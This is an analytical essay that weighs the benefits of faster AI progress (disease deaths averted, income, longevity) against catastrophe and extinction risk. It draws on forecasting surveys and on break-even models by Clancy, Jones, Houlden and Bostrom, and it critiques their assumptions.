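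The 14% is probably too low now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that LEAP's experts and superforecasters made in the spring of 2026. The median forecast in both groups was that, by the end of the year, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours, with 80% reliability. Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed in May. Even so, the median expert did not expect AI to outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work until 2050. If that is right, much of the benefit would come after 2050, and these totals would not include it.

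### Which gains need more capable models

The calculation so far counts the whole gap between the scenarios as a benefit of more capable AI, but existing models, specialized systems and better health services could close some of it.

Existing tools might close most of the gap for the three infectious diseases. Doctors can already cure most tuberculosis and control HIV with drugs. Many LEAP forecasters doubted that treatments discovered by AI would do much to reduce deaths in the near term, citing poverty and inadequate health systems. Several thought AI could help by reducing poverty. A pause would slow this if growth depends on better models, but a health ministry could still buy more drugs or use today's models to support nurses.

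Existing AI can improve breast cancer screening, and a pause in AI progress would not take that gain away. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI sorted the mammograms for reading by one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists spot tumors. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and AI did not increase false alarms.

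The AI was Transpara 1.7.0, a specialized system for reading breast images (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). The researchers enrolled the women between April 2021 and December 2022, almost entirely before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hospitals elsewhere could adopt such a system without further progress in frontier AI.

It is harder to say how many lives this would save, because the results do not include deaths. Screening can catch more cancers partly by finding tumors that would never have caused harm, so it is reassuring that the improvement in detection held for invasive cancers. The rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings is a better sign of benefit. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

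A pause in AI progress might reduce the gains from protein design. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general-purpose models that designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 proposed shapes for small proteins meant to bind to five targets, while specialized models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 designs bound their targets, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report. That success rate is 10.9%, compared with 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized model, though the comparison is rough because the experiments were separate.

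On a computer benchmark, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, but 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's latest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. A pause that began before OpenAI trained that model would have prevented this improvement. It is less clear whether patients would have lost anything. In *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, OpenAI cautioned about an earlier specialized model that such computer tests are often of limited value because better scores may not mean more useful proteins. Researchers could also keep improving specialized models during a pause that covered only general-purpose ones. A protein that binds its target is also still far from being a safe and effective drug.

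### Fifty years of biology in five

The optimists' case depends on AI much more capable than GPT-6.2. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* that "powerful AI" could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. Amodei defines powerful AI as a system smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields that can work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It would do a biologist's whole job, including planning experiments and telling people or robots how to carry them out.

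Amodei argues that a few major discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. The same people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could also have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Since most such discoveries don't depend on one another, he thinks many AI researchers could pursue them at once and make them at least ten times as fast. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because cells and animals grow at their own speed.

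A familiar objection to this forecast is that clinical trials are slow. Amodei replies that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. A drug with a large effect can pass much faster. The mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 took nine months.

If Amodei is right, the LEAP figures greatly understate the harm from delay. Amodei thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more. Cancer now kills about 10 million people a year, so reaching that point a year late would mean more than 9 million additional deaths. Amodei also thinks the human lifespan could double to 150 years, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes much longer lives. Amodei's company sells AI, which is a reason for caution, but the essay lays out its reasoning clearly enough for others to check.

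*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) agrees that AI will be transformative but expects people and organizations to set the pace. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. The three researchers think these limits could change. They want research into whether computer simulation could replace some testing, and how regulators could change their procedures to make use of faster discovery.

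Other observers also see delays after discovery. The World Economic Forum's *Strategic Choices in the Age of AI* describes the bottleneck in the life sciences as moving from research to development and evidence gathering. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) notes that even before that stage, biology has advanced more slowly with AI than mathematics has, because it depends on laboratory work. The Swedish trial took nearly five years from the first enrollment to the published result, even though the software it tested needed no new discovery.

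The benefits lost in a pause depend on what better models would change. Suppose AI can supply 200 promising drugs a year but hospitals can test only 50. A year without better models would shorten the backlog without delaying any trials. But if a better model doubled the share of tested drugs that work, the same 50 trials would produce twice as many treatments, and the pause would delay the extra ones. Amodei expects better candidates as well as more of them. That seems plausible for diseases that nobody understands well, such as Alzheimer's, and much less so for tuberculosis, where patients die because they can't get drugs that already work.

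The LEAP panel's forecasts are closer to Kapoor and colleagues' view. In the rapid scenario, AI researchers can reduce years of work to months or even days, which is much of what Amodei assumes. The median expert still expects US life expectancy to be 95 in 2100, far below 150. The panel's forecast and Amodei's differ mainly in how quickly research leads to longer lives. The experts in Karger and colleagues' survey similarly disagreed about how quickly capable AI leads to growth.

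An analyst can allow for this by multiplying the loss from delay by the chance of reaching the rapid path and by the share of the gain that needs more capable models. If the chance is 14% and the share is one-half, a year's delay leads to about 80,000 additional deaths from the three infectious diseases by 2050. If the chance is 50% and the share is nine-tenths, it leads to about 520,000. Both shares are guesses, and the right share probably differs for each disease.

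## Break-even calculations that set harms against gains

The break-even risk is the added risk from AI at which expected harms equal expected gains. An analyst can calculate it without knowing how much risk AI actually adds, and then only has to judge whether the actual added risk is above or below that level, not estimate its exact probability.

The fullest break-even calculation covers science as a whole. The economist Matt Clancy led a program at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy that aimed to make research more productive. He told 80,000 Hours that some people there worried faster science would also bring engineered pandemics sooner. To find out whether they were right, Clancy compared a world where science continues with one where it stops for a year, in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024).

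### One family's choice

Clancy starts with a simple case in which a child is born just as science reaches the point where a small group could engineer a deadly virus. From then on, in what Clancy calls the "time of perils", everyone faces an extra annual chance *d* of dying in an engineered pandemic. The child's parent can't prevent this danger, but can delay it by a year by holding science back for a year.

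If the parent lets science go ahead, the child spends one more year in danger. A death in that year would cost the child's life and also the life of the grandchild who would have followed. With *U* as the value of a lifetime, the expected cost is 2*dU*. The benefits of the extra year of science take so long to arrive that only the grandchild gets them. Higher income raises the value of the grandchild's life by a fraction *x*, and better health by a fraction *y*. The two sides are equal when

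2*dU* = (*x* + *y*)*U*, or *d* = (*x* + *y*) ÷ 2

Clancy estimates that a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25%, which adds about 0.125% to the value of a life. World life expectancy has been rising by about four months a year, and he credits science with 56% of that rise, which adds another 0.26%. The break-even value of *d* is half the sum, or about 0.2% a year.

### The full model

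The full model replaces the family with everyone alive now and in the future. Each year that a person is alive counts for

2 + ln(income ÷ today's income)

and each year that they are dead counts for nothing. The logarithm means that an extra 1% of income is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. One year of healthy life at today's income is worth as much as raising 200 people's incomes by 1% for a year.

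Break-even calculations depend heavily on when the harms and benefits arrive. Clancy estimates that research takes 20 years to become technology in rich countries and another 54 years to reach the average person in the world, so the benefits of this year's science start in 74 years. A virus can cross the world in weeks, so the danger starts as soon as the most advanced laboratories make it possible, which Clancy estimates will be in about 15 years. For the 59 years in between, faster science adds danger and no benefit.

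Clancy gives future people the same moral weight as present ones, but he doubts that anyone can predict their lives. He assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer help predict anything, which works like a 2% discount rate in the calculation. An effect 15 years away keeps 74% of its weight, and one 74 years away 22%. Because the dangers come before the benefits, a high rate favors caution.

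### Getting the risk from the 2022 tournament

Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament weren't asked for *d*, so Clancy derived it from their forecasts. Some may have given pandemics a low probability only because they expected AI to transform the world first, or something else to destroy it, so he adjusted the forecasts to apply to a world that goes on much as before. He then looked for a jump in the annual risk that would fit the forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

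The annual chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity rises from 0.04% to 0.08% around 2038 in the superforecasters' estimates, and from 0.18% to 0.58% around 2037 in the biosecurity experts' estimates. To estimate deaths, Clancy assumed that pandemics killing between 1% and 10% of humanity kill 2% on average, and that worse ones kill 20% unless they kill everyone.

The added mortality in the time of perils is 0.0021% a year based on the superforecasters' answers and 0.0385% based on the experts'. In a world of 8.05 billion people, that is about 170,000 or 3.1 million additional expected deaths a year. Clancy concedes that the evidence for any such increase is weak, because the forecasts vary more between forecasters than between periods.

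### What a dollar of science is worth

Clancy reports the value of science as a multiple of the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He ran the model with two accounts of health. In the simple one, a year of science permanently raises the growth rate of the population. The more realistic one uses American life tables, lets medical gains shrink over time and holds the number of births constant, so it counts only the lives of people who are actually born.

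| Added mortality a year | Expected deaths a year | Return, simple health model | Return, realistic health model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 331 | 69 |
| 0.0021% (superforecasters) | 170,000 | 326 | 68 |
| 0.0385% (experts) | 3.1 million | 239 | 48 |
| 0.13% (break-even, realistic) | 11 million | — | 0 |
| 0.15% (break-even, simple) | 12 million | 0 | — |

Clancy prefers the realistic version, which gives his headline return of about 70 times the benchmark. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he used that figure to estimate the value of making science more productive. The world spends about $360 billion a year on science. If a funder could make it 10% more productive for $1 billion a year, the gain would be about $2.5 trillion a year.

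The two versions' estimates of the value of science differ by a factor of nearly five, but their break-even risks are almost the same. Starting the time of perils next year instead of in 15 years also makes little difference, lowering the simple model's break-even from 0.15% to 0.13%. At 0.15%, engineered pandemics would kill 1% of humanity every six or seven years. The experts' forecast is about a quarter of that level, and the superforecasters' is about one-seventieth. On either forecast, the benefits of science exceed the harms as long as civilization survives.

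### If civilization can end

A pandemic that killed everyone would also prevent everything that people might have gone on to do. Clancy uses the tournament answers to derive an annual extinction risk in the time of perils. The risk is 1 in 625,000 based on the superforecasters' answers and 1 in 4,375 based on the experts', which is about 140 times as high. The two groups differ much less on ordinary mortality, where the ratio is 18.

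Bringing the danger forward by a year adds one more year of this risk. The extra expected loss is roughly the annual chance of extinction multiplied by the value of the whole future after the era the model covers. Clancy measures that value in years of the world's present well-being, meaning what eight billion people enjoy in a year at today's incomes.

In the realistic model with the superforecasters' mortality forecast, a year of science is worth about 11 days of the world's present well-being. A 1-in-625,000 chance of losing the future cancels that gain if the future is worth about 19,000 years of present well-being. With the experts' numbers, a year of science is worth about 8 days and the chance of losing the future is 1 in 4,375, so the break-even falls to 95 years. In the simple health model, the break-even is about 91,000 years with the superforecasters' numbers and 472 years with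 the experts'.

Many people would say that humanity's future is worth more than 95 years of the present, but fewer would be confident that it is worth more than 19,000. Its value depends partly on the discount rate. If the population stays constant and incomes grow by 1% a year, the British Treasury's 1.5% rate for health makes the future worth about 89 years, and the gains from science narrowly outweigh the harms even on the experts' forecasts. But one percentage point of that rate allows for catastrophes and other risks. Without it, the rate is 0.5% and the future is worth about 400 years, so on the same forecasts the harms clearly outweigh the gains in the realistic model.

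Clancy thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. Participants in the tournament also predicted one another's forecasts, and those who did this best gave lower risks. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Clancy suggests that the best predictors understood both sides' arguments. Another explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, so anyone with an unusually high estimate would probably overestimate everyone else's, whether or not they understood the arguments.

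Clancy's other evidence is that people who worry about AI seem to worry more about other risks too. The third of participants most concerned about AI gave a 0.14% chance that an asteroid, volcano or other natural event would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 0.01% among the least concerned third. AI has no obvious bearing on asteroids, so this does look like general pessimism, which may also have led some people to study catastrophes. Clancy cites track records too, but they give him little support, because the Forecasting Research Institute has since reported that the two groups were equally accurate on the tournament's early questions.

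If the experts are right, Clancy still sees an even chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, and another even chance that faster science would help people get through the dangerous period. That leaves about a 6% chance overall that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He declines to multiply this by the value of the future because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. But a 6% chance of a 1-in-4,375 risk is about 1 in 70,000, and science is worth about 10 days, so the risk would outweigh the benefit if the future were worth more than roughly 2,000 years. This ignores the lives that faster science might save by shortening the dangerous period. Still, 2,000 years is not an outlandish value for the future of humanity, so Clancy's odds don't settle whether faster science is worth the risk.

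### Science is not AI

Clancy's time of perils covers only biological dangers. He left out the risks of AI itself because companies drive AI progress, while academic researchers still make most of the basic discoveries in the life sciences. The pause in science that he models would not stop an AI company from training a larger model.

AI nevertheless has a large effect on Clancy's results. Of the 2% annual chance that past trends stop applying, 1.6 percentage points come from the chance that AI transforms society. The main model excludes whatever happens after past trends stop applying, because Clancy assumes it would be the same with or without the extra year of science. The model therefore leaves out the period in which AI would do most of its good or harm.

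The case most favorable to science assumes that researchers have already published everything an attacker would need, and that amateurs lack only an AI system able to guide them. Pausing science would then not delay the time of perils, and Clancy finds that science is worth continuing at any level of risk short of certain death. But under the same assumptions, AI progress starts the time of perils, so pausing AI would delay it.

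### Twelve million deaths against 12,000

Clancy's break-even is far higher than the estimate in Righetti's model of lone attackers. The break-even is an added risk of 0.15% a year, or about 12 million deaths, while Righetti's central estimate is that AI would add 12,000, a thousand times fewer. The top of Righetti's 90% range is 305,000 deaths a year in total, a fortieth of the break-even.

That wide margin doesn't settle the question, because the 12 million is what a year of all the world's science can offset, and a year of AI progress may be worth more or less. Clancy's family formula gives a rough estimate. On the previous section's figures, reaching the rapid path a year late would leave American incomes about 1% lower in every later year and life expectancy about seven weeks lower. Those losses are worth about 0.5% and 0.17% of a lifetime, so the break-even is about 0.34% a year. If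 the rapid path has only a 14% chance, the break-even falls to about 0.05%, or 4 million deaths a year. That is still more than 300 times Righetti's estimate, though it assumes that the whole world gains as much as Americans do.

The 12,000 deaths are also only part of the harm, since Righetti's model excludes states and larger groups. Including them could greatly narrow the margin, but only a very large addition would close it.

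The more serious problem is that expected deaths don't distinguish between the kinds of events that cause them. Righetti's 12,000 come from epidemics that kill about 2.5 million people each. The superforecasters' annual extinction risk of 1 in 625,000 also works out to about 13,000 expected deaths a year. Against a break-even of 12 million, the two risks look equally small, but humanity would recover from the epidemics. The thousandfold margin is good evidence that AI-assisted epidemics of ordinary size don't outweigh the benefits of progress, but it provides no evidence about extinction.

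### A comparison within one panel

The LEAP surveys allow an illustration in which the same panel forecast both the harms and the gains of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on risks, the median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 was 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity, so with 8.3 billion people alive the four extra points amount to at least

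0.04 × 0.10 × 8.3 billion = 33 million expected deaths

Based on the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on benefits, rapid AI progress would prevent 14.4 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria by 2050 if the gain grows steadily. This is less than half the expected toll from misuse.

The 33 million deaths include all AI causes, so they are the right total for deciding whether to pause. If we count only deaths from misuse, the harm equals the gain when misuse accounts for about 43% of the added risk (14.4 ÷ 33.2). Below that share, the gain from progress against the three diseases is greater than the harm from misuse.

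The panel didn't estimate the misuse share, but a share of 43% would mean about 600,000 expected deaths a year from misuse, 50 times Righetti's estimate for lone attackers. The superforecasters' answers in the 2022 tournament imply an increase of 170,000 deaths a year from all engineered pandemics, while the experts' answers imply an increase of 3.1 million. So the result of this comparison, like Clancy's, depends on which group one believes.

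### Adding income and longer lives

Gains against three diseases are a small part of what people hope for from AI. The other gains are easier to add if all harms and gains are discounted at the 1.5% health rate, with the catastrophe risk spread evenly over the 24 years to 2050. The harm is then 27.7 million deaths and the disease gain 11.3 million, so the break-even share hardly changes.

By the previous section's estimate, the United States would lose $84 trillion in income by 2050 if it never reached the rapid path. At $10 million per statistical life, that loss is equivalent to 8.4 million deaths.

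The United States has about 340 million people and a life expectancy of about 79 years, or roughly 4.3 million people at each year of age. Lowering death rates enough to add one year to life expectancy therefore saves about 4.3 million life-years each year. If the gap in life expectancy between the scenarios widens steadily to ten years by 2100, the total gain by 2050 is 174 million life-years. That is equivalent to preventing 4.4 million deaths that would each have come 40 years early, or 3.4 million after discounting.

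| Gains counted to 2050 | Equivalent deaths prevented | Misuse share at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Three diseases | 11.3 million | 41% |
| Plus US income at $10 million per life | 19.7 million | 71% |
| Plus US life expectancy | 23.1 million | 83% |
| The same three gains, with income at $2.7 million per life | 45.8 million | Over 100% |

A share over 100% means that the gains exceed all of the added AI risk, including loss of control. The last row reaches that point only because it uses the OECD's world value of a statistical life instead of the American one, so each dollar of income counts for more lives. Faster growth would have nearly as much effect. If growth were about 4%, the figure Karger and colleagues report for experts in general, instead of the economists' 3.5%, the income gain would rise to 13 million equivalent deaths, and the three gains together would equal the full 27.7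 million even at $10 million per life.

The table also compares a worldwide harm with income and longevity gains for Americans alone, who are about 4% of humanity. If another 460 million people, roughly the population of the European Union, gained as much life expectancy as Americans, that would be enough to raise the 83% to 100%. But someone who thinks a dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one would give much of the American income gain less weight.

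Higher death tolls, by contrast, would lower the break-even shares. The 33 million figure is based on every catastrophe killing exactly 10% of humanity, the minimum under the survey's definition. If such events instead kill 20% on average, as Clancy assumes, every share in the table halves, and the three gains together offset misuse only if misuse makes up less than 42% of the added risk. Any chance of extinction would lower the shares further.

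The calculations above compare reaching the rapid path with never reaching it. A one-year delay causes more deaths relative to the risk it avoids. By 2050 it would lead to 1.15 million more deaths from the three diseases and avoid one year of added catastrophe risk, or about 1.4 million expected deaths from all AI causes. The break-even share is then about double the 43%, because the disease gain keeps growing while the annual risk, in this illustration, stays the same.

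The break-even share depends less than one might expect on the chance of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' forecasts without assuming a scenario as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Both are about a quarter of the way from the forecast for slow progress to the one for rapid progress. If the gains should also be weighted by a quarter, harms and gains shrink by the same proportion and the break-even share doesn't change.

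### The trouble with subtracting medians

The four-point difference between the scenarios is between medians, but an expected value should be calculated from means. Suppose three experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 4% if progress is slow, and at 0.5%, 5% and 30% if it is rapid. The medians differ by 4 points, as in the survey, but the means differ by about 10. The expected toll would then be 84 million instead of 33 million, and the break-even share for the three diseases would fall from 43% to 17%.

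The disease forecasts can't be skewed in the same way, because rapid progress can't prevent more deaths than would otherwise occur. At the slow scenario's median of 1.65 million deaths in 2050, it could prevent at most 1.65 million that year, however optimistic a few respondents are. Using medians for both harms and gains therefore probably makes AI look better than it should when cured diseases are the only gains counted. Income gains have no such limit. The median expert sees a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10% in advanced economies in 2050, so the mean income gain could also be far above the median.

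Clancy's values for *d* come from medians too. About a tenth of the superforecasters put the chance of an engineered pandemic at or above the experts' median of 10.25%, so the superforecasters' mean estimate of the risk is probably well above the figure he uses for them.

Medians also don't show how each person's answers are related. The expert with the median view of catastrophe may not be the one with the median view of medicine. People who expect AI to change everything may give high numbers for both, in which case most of the panel could think the gains exceed the harms even if the medians suggest otherwise, or the reverse. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem when it estimated AI's share of all catastrophic risk, by calculating the share for each respondent before taking the median. It could likewise calculate the balance of gains and harms for each person who answered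 both the survey on risks and the one on benefits, but it would also need to ask them what share of the risk comes from misuse.

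## How much extinction risk would be worth taking for growth and longer lives

Clancy declined to weigh extinction against the benefits of science, because the answer depends on the value of humanity's whole future. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, attempts that comparison for AI. In one future, people never use an advanced AI system, and incomes grow by 2% a year. In the other, they use it and incomes grow by 10% a year, but there is a one-time chance at the start that the AI kills everyone. Jones calculates the chance of extinction at which the two futures are equally good.

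### What faster growth is worth

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a curvature parameter, γ. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, as in Clancy's model, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling.

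Jones sets the scale by valuing a year of life at $250,000, about six times what an average American consumes in a year. With γ at 2, the well-being from a year of life is then

7 − 1/*c*

where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, and being dead counts as zero. A year at today's consumption is worth 6 and a year with unlimited wealth is worth 7, so growth can't improve a year of life by more than a sixth.

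In the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones assumes that 1% of people die each year, and discounts the future by another 1% after allowing for births. Adding up well-being over all future years gives

without AI: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 325

with AI: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

AI raises the total by about 5%, from 325 to 341.7, so it is worth using only if the chance of extinction is below 4.9% (1 − 325 ÷ 341.7). The table gives Jones's cutoffs for other assumptions.

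| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Unlimited income at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones's best-known figure, 33%, comes from a simpler version in which a society chooses how long to run an AI that adds 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction each year. The society should stop when the value of a year of life, divided by a year's consumption, reaches ten, the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. With logarithmic utility, that happens after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk has reached 33%. If γ, the curvature of utility, is 2, the society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, the total risk is about 2%. In slides from 2025, Jones summarizes the cutoff for both values of γ as 2% or less.

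Even with logarithmic utility, the 33% figure is sensitive to the assumed annual risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, the society should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption. A year of life is already worth six times that, so the society should never switch the AI on.

Jones finds the lower cutoffs more believable. With logarithmic utility, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for unlimited income, an implication he calls unappealing. Growth of 10% is also far more than most forecasters expect. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expects that rapid AI progress would raise growth from 2.5% to 3.5%. For that increase, the same formula with γ at 2 gives a cutoff of only 1.2%.

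Poorer people have more to gain. For someone who consumes half as much as the average American, a year of life is worth 2.5 times a year's consumption, rather than six times. In the simpler version with γ at 2, that person should be willing to start the AI at any annual risk below 4%, compared with 1.7% for the average American.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In the table's last column, AI also cuts the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With γ at 2, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. Longer lives account for nearly all of that. If AI halved the death rate without speeding up growth, the formula would still give 26%.

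In this model, extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do, and a death from cancer counts the same as a death caused by AI. Tom Houlden illustrates the size of the effect with a simple example in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024). Someone who discounts their own future by 1% a year, and has a 1% chance of dying each year, can expect 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50, discounted years of life. Halving the death rate raises this to 1 ÷ 0.015, or 67. A 25% chance of extinction brings it back to 50.

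The LEAP experts expect a much smaller gain than a doubling of life expectancy, however. Their median forecast of US life expectancy in 2100 is only ten years higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. If that ten-year gain came all at once, Houlden's calculation would justify a risk of about 6%. Because the gain would come gradually, the justified risk is lower.

Jones also points out that his model treats the certain death of 10% of the population as exactly as bad as a 10% chance of human extinction. The cutoff would be lower for anyone who thinks the extinction risk is worse.

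### Counting later generations

Jones's model includes people not yet born but discounts their well-being. Giving them more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and an AI that brings unlimited income but no medical progress, lowering the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the well-being lost to extinction counts for more. If the AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and a planner who barely discounts the future puts enormous value on that growth.

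Houlden separates how much people discount their own later years from how much a planner discounts later generations. If people discount their own later years by 1% a year, an AI that doubled life expectancy and made everyone immensely rich would justify an extinction risk of about 25%, even if the planner gives later generations nearly full weight.

Both figures depend on the assumption that the death rate would never fall without AI. Suppose instead that humanity lasts another 10,000 years, and slower research would double lifespans a century later than AI would. AI would then double the years of life in only one century out of a hundred, raising the total by about 0.5%. A planner who counts every generation equally should therefore accept an extinction risk of about 0.5%. A large gamble is justified only if no safer route could achieve the gains, or if people in the far future count for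 little.

Houlden also lets incomes grow by 2% a year while the AI is off. With nearly logarithmic utility and an annual risk of 1%, this cuts the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, and the total risk from about 31% to 14%.

He then considers pauses, assuming AI would bring 30% growth. A six-month pause that lowers the later annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9% reduces welfare in most cases because it delays the growth. It helps only when extra income keeps much of its value as people get richer, and even then only if the planner discounts the future little or the risk falls to 0.9%.

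For longer pauses, Houlden assumes that the risk falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In his original results, a pause was rarely the best choice, but in August 2025 he reported an error. The code had found the best choice among similar ones instead of the best overall, and in the corrected results a pause is best in some cases. The original table therefore probably understates the value of waiting. For example, with γ at 2, a 2% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, a pause of about 15 years is better than immediate use, though it raises welfare by only about 1%.

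### A risky operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give those now alive the longest and best lives. He leaves out people not yet born. He compares those now alive to a patient who will die without surgery but may also die during it. About 170,000 people now die every day.

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

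(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 = 97%

The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of the result comes from the 1,400 years. The cutoff would be 33% if success added 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, and 20% if it added ten. Discounting matters almost as much. At 3% a year, the rate Bostrom uses in most of his later models, a life expectancy of 40 years counts as 18 discounted years and one of 1,400 counts as 33, so the cutoff falls from 97% to 44%.

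The formula also treats a coin flip between dying and doubling one's remaining lifespan as a fair bet. Bostrom accepts that few people would take it, and his fuller models give extra years less value as a life gets longer.

### Launching now or later

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year, while people go on dying at the ordinary rate. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk saves more expected life than the delay costs. His formula for the best launch date implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

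(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the annual death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* is the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. With no safety progress, *r* is zero and the formula gives 97% again.

| Fall in risk each year | Launch once risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
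|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

This table has 31 years where Bostrom's has 14.3, which a commenter identified as an error in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The waits are longest when the risk is high and falls slowly. If the risk falls quickly, the best time to launch comes soon, and if it barely falls, waiting achieves little.

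Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore favors reaching that point quickly and slowing down before release. In one scenario, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months, then at 25% for a year, and more slowly after that. With a 3% discount rate, the best pause before release is nine months if the risk starts at 20%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50%.

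He then supposes that nobody knows the initial risk but that developers can run imperfect safety tests. In the same scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average extinction risk at launch from 20% to 17%, which most people would still consider an appalling risk to take.

A pause would do less harm if the death rate were lower. Bostrom calculates that if doctors could soon cut age-related deaths by 90% without superintelligence, a 50-year delay would cause less loss of life than a ten-year delay does now. The best date for superintelligence to arrive also differs from person to person, since the old and the sick can't wait as long as the young.

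### The objections to Bostrom's calculation

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to almost every part of this framework. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that Bostrom ignores what people want, which includes a future for humanity as well as long lives for themselves. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom never discusses consent. Bostrom says he is considering only existing people, but Häggström regards this as a way to disown reckless conclusions that readers will draw anyway.

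Bostrom answered similar criticisms in the online discussion. He does not think that counting only existing people is the correct moral view, but he considers it one part of a reasonable view and worth studying separately. On consent, he compared his analysis to advice for a patient who still makes the final decision. That is a good defense of doing the calculation, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to launch, because the risk would fall on many people, some of whom would refuse it.

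The commenter who found the slip in Bostrom's table also objected to a footnote in which Bostrom allows the probability of doom to be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose launching AI would certainly kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Under Bostrom's simple formula, this is exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Most people would find launching on those terms monstrous, and the 97% chance of extinction is arguably worse because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants.

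Bostrom replied that his formula shows when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to distinguish a lottery that kills people from allowing technology to advance, and that some people would object to the lottery's unequal outcomes. The first point is fair, but the appeal to "allowing" is weaker because a developer who launches a system with a high chance of killing everyone is also doing something to them. The commenter also noted that the problem isn't limited to the simple formula. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's timing model comes when the risk is still 32%.

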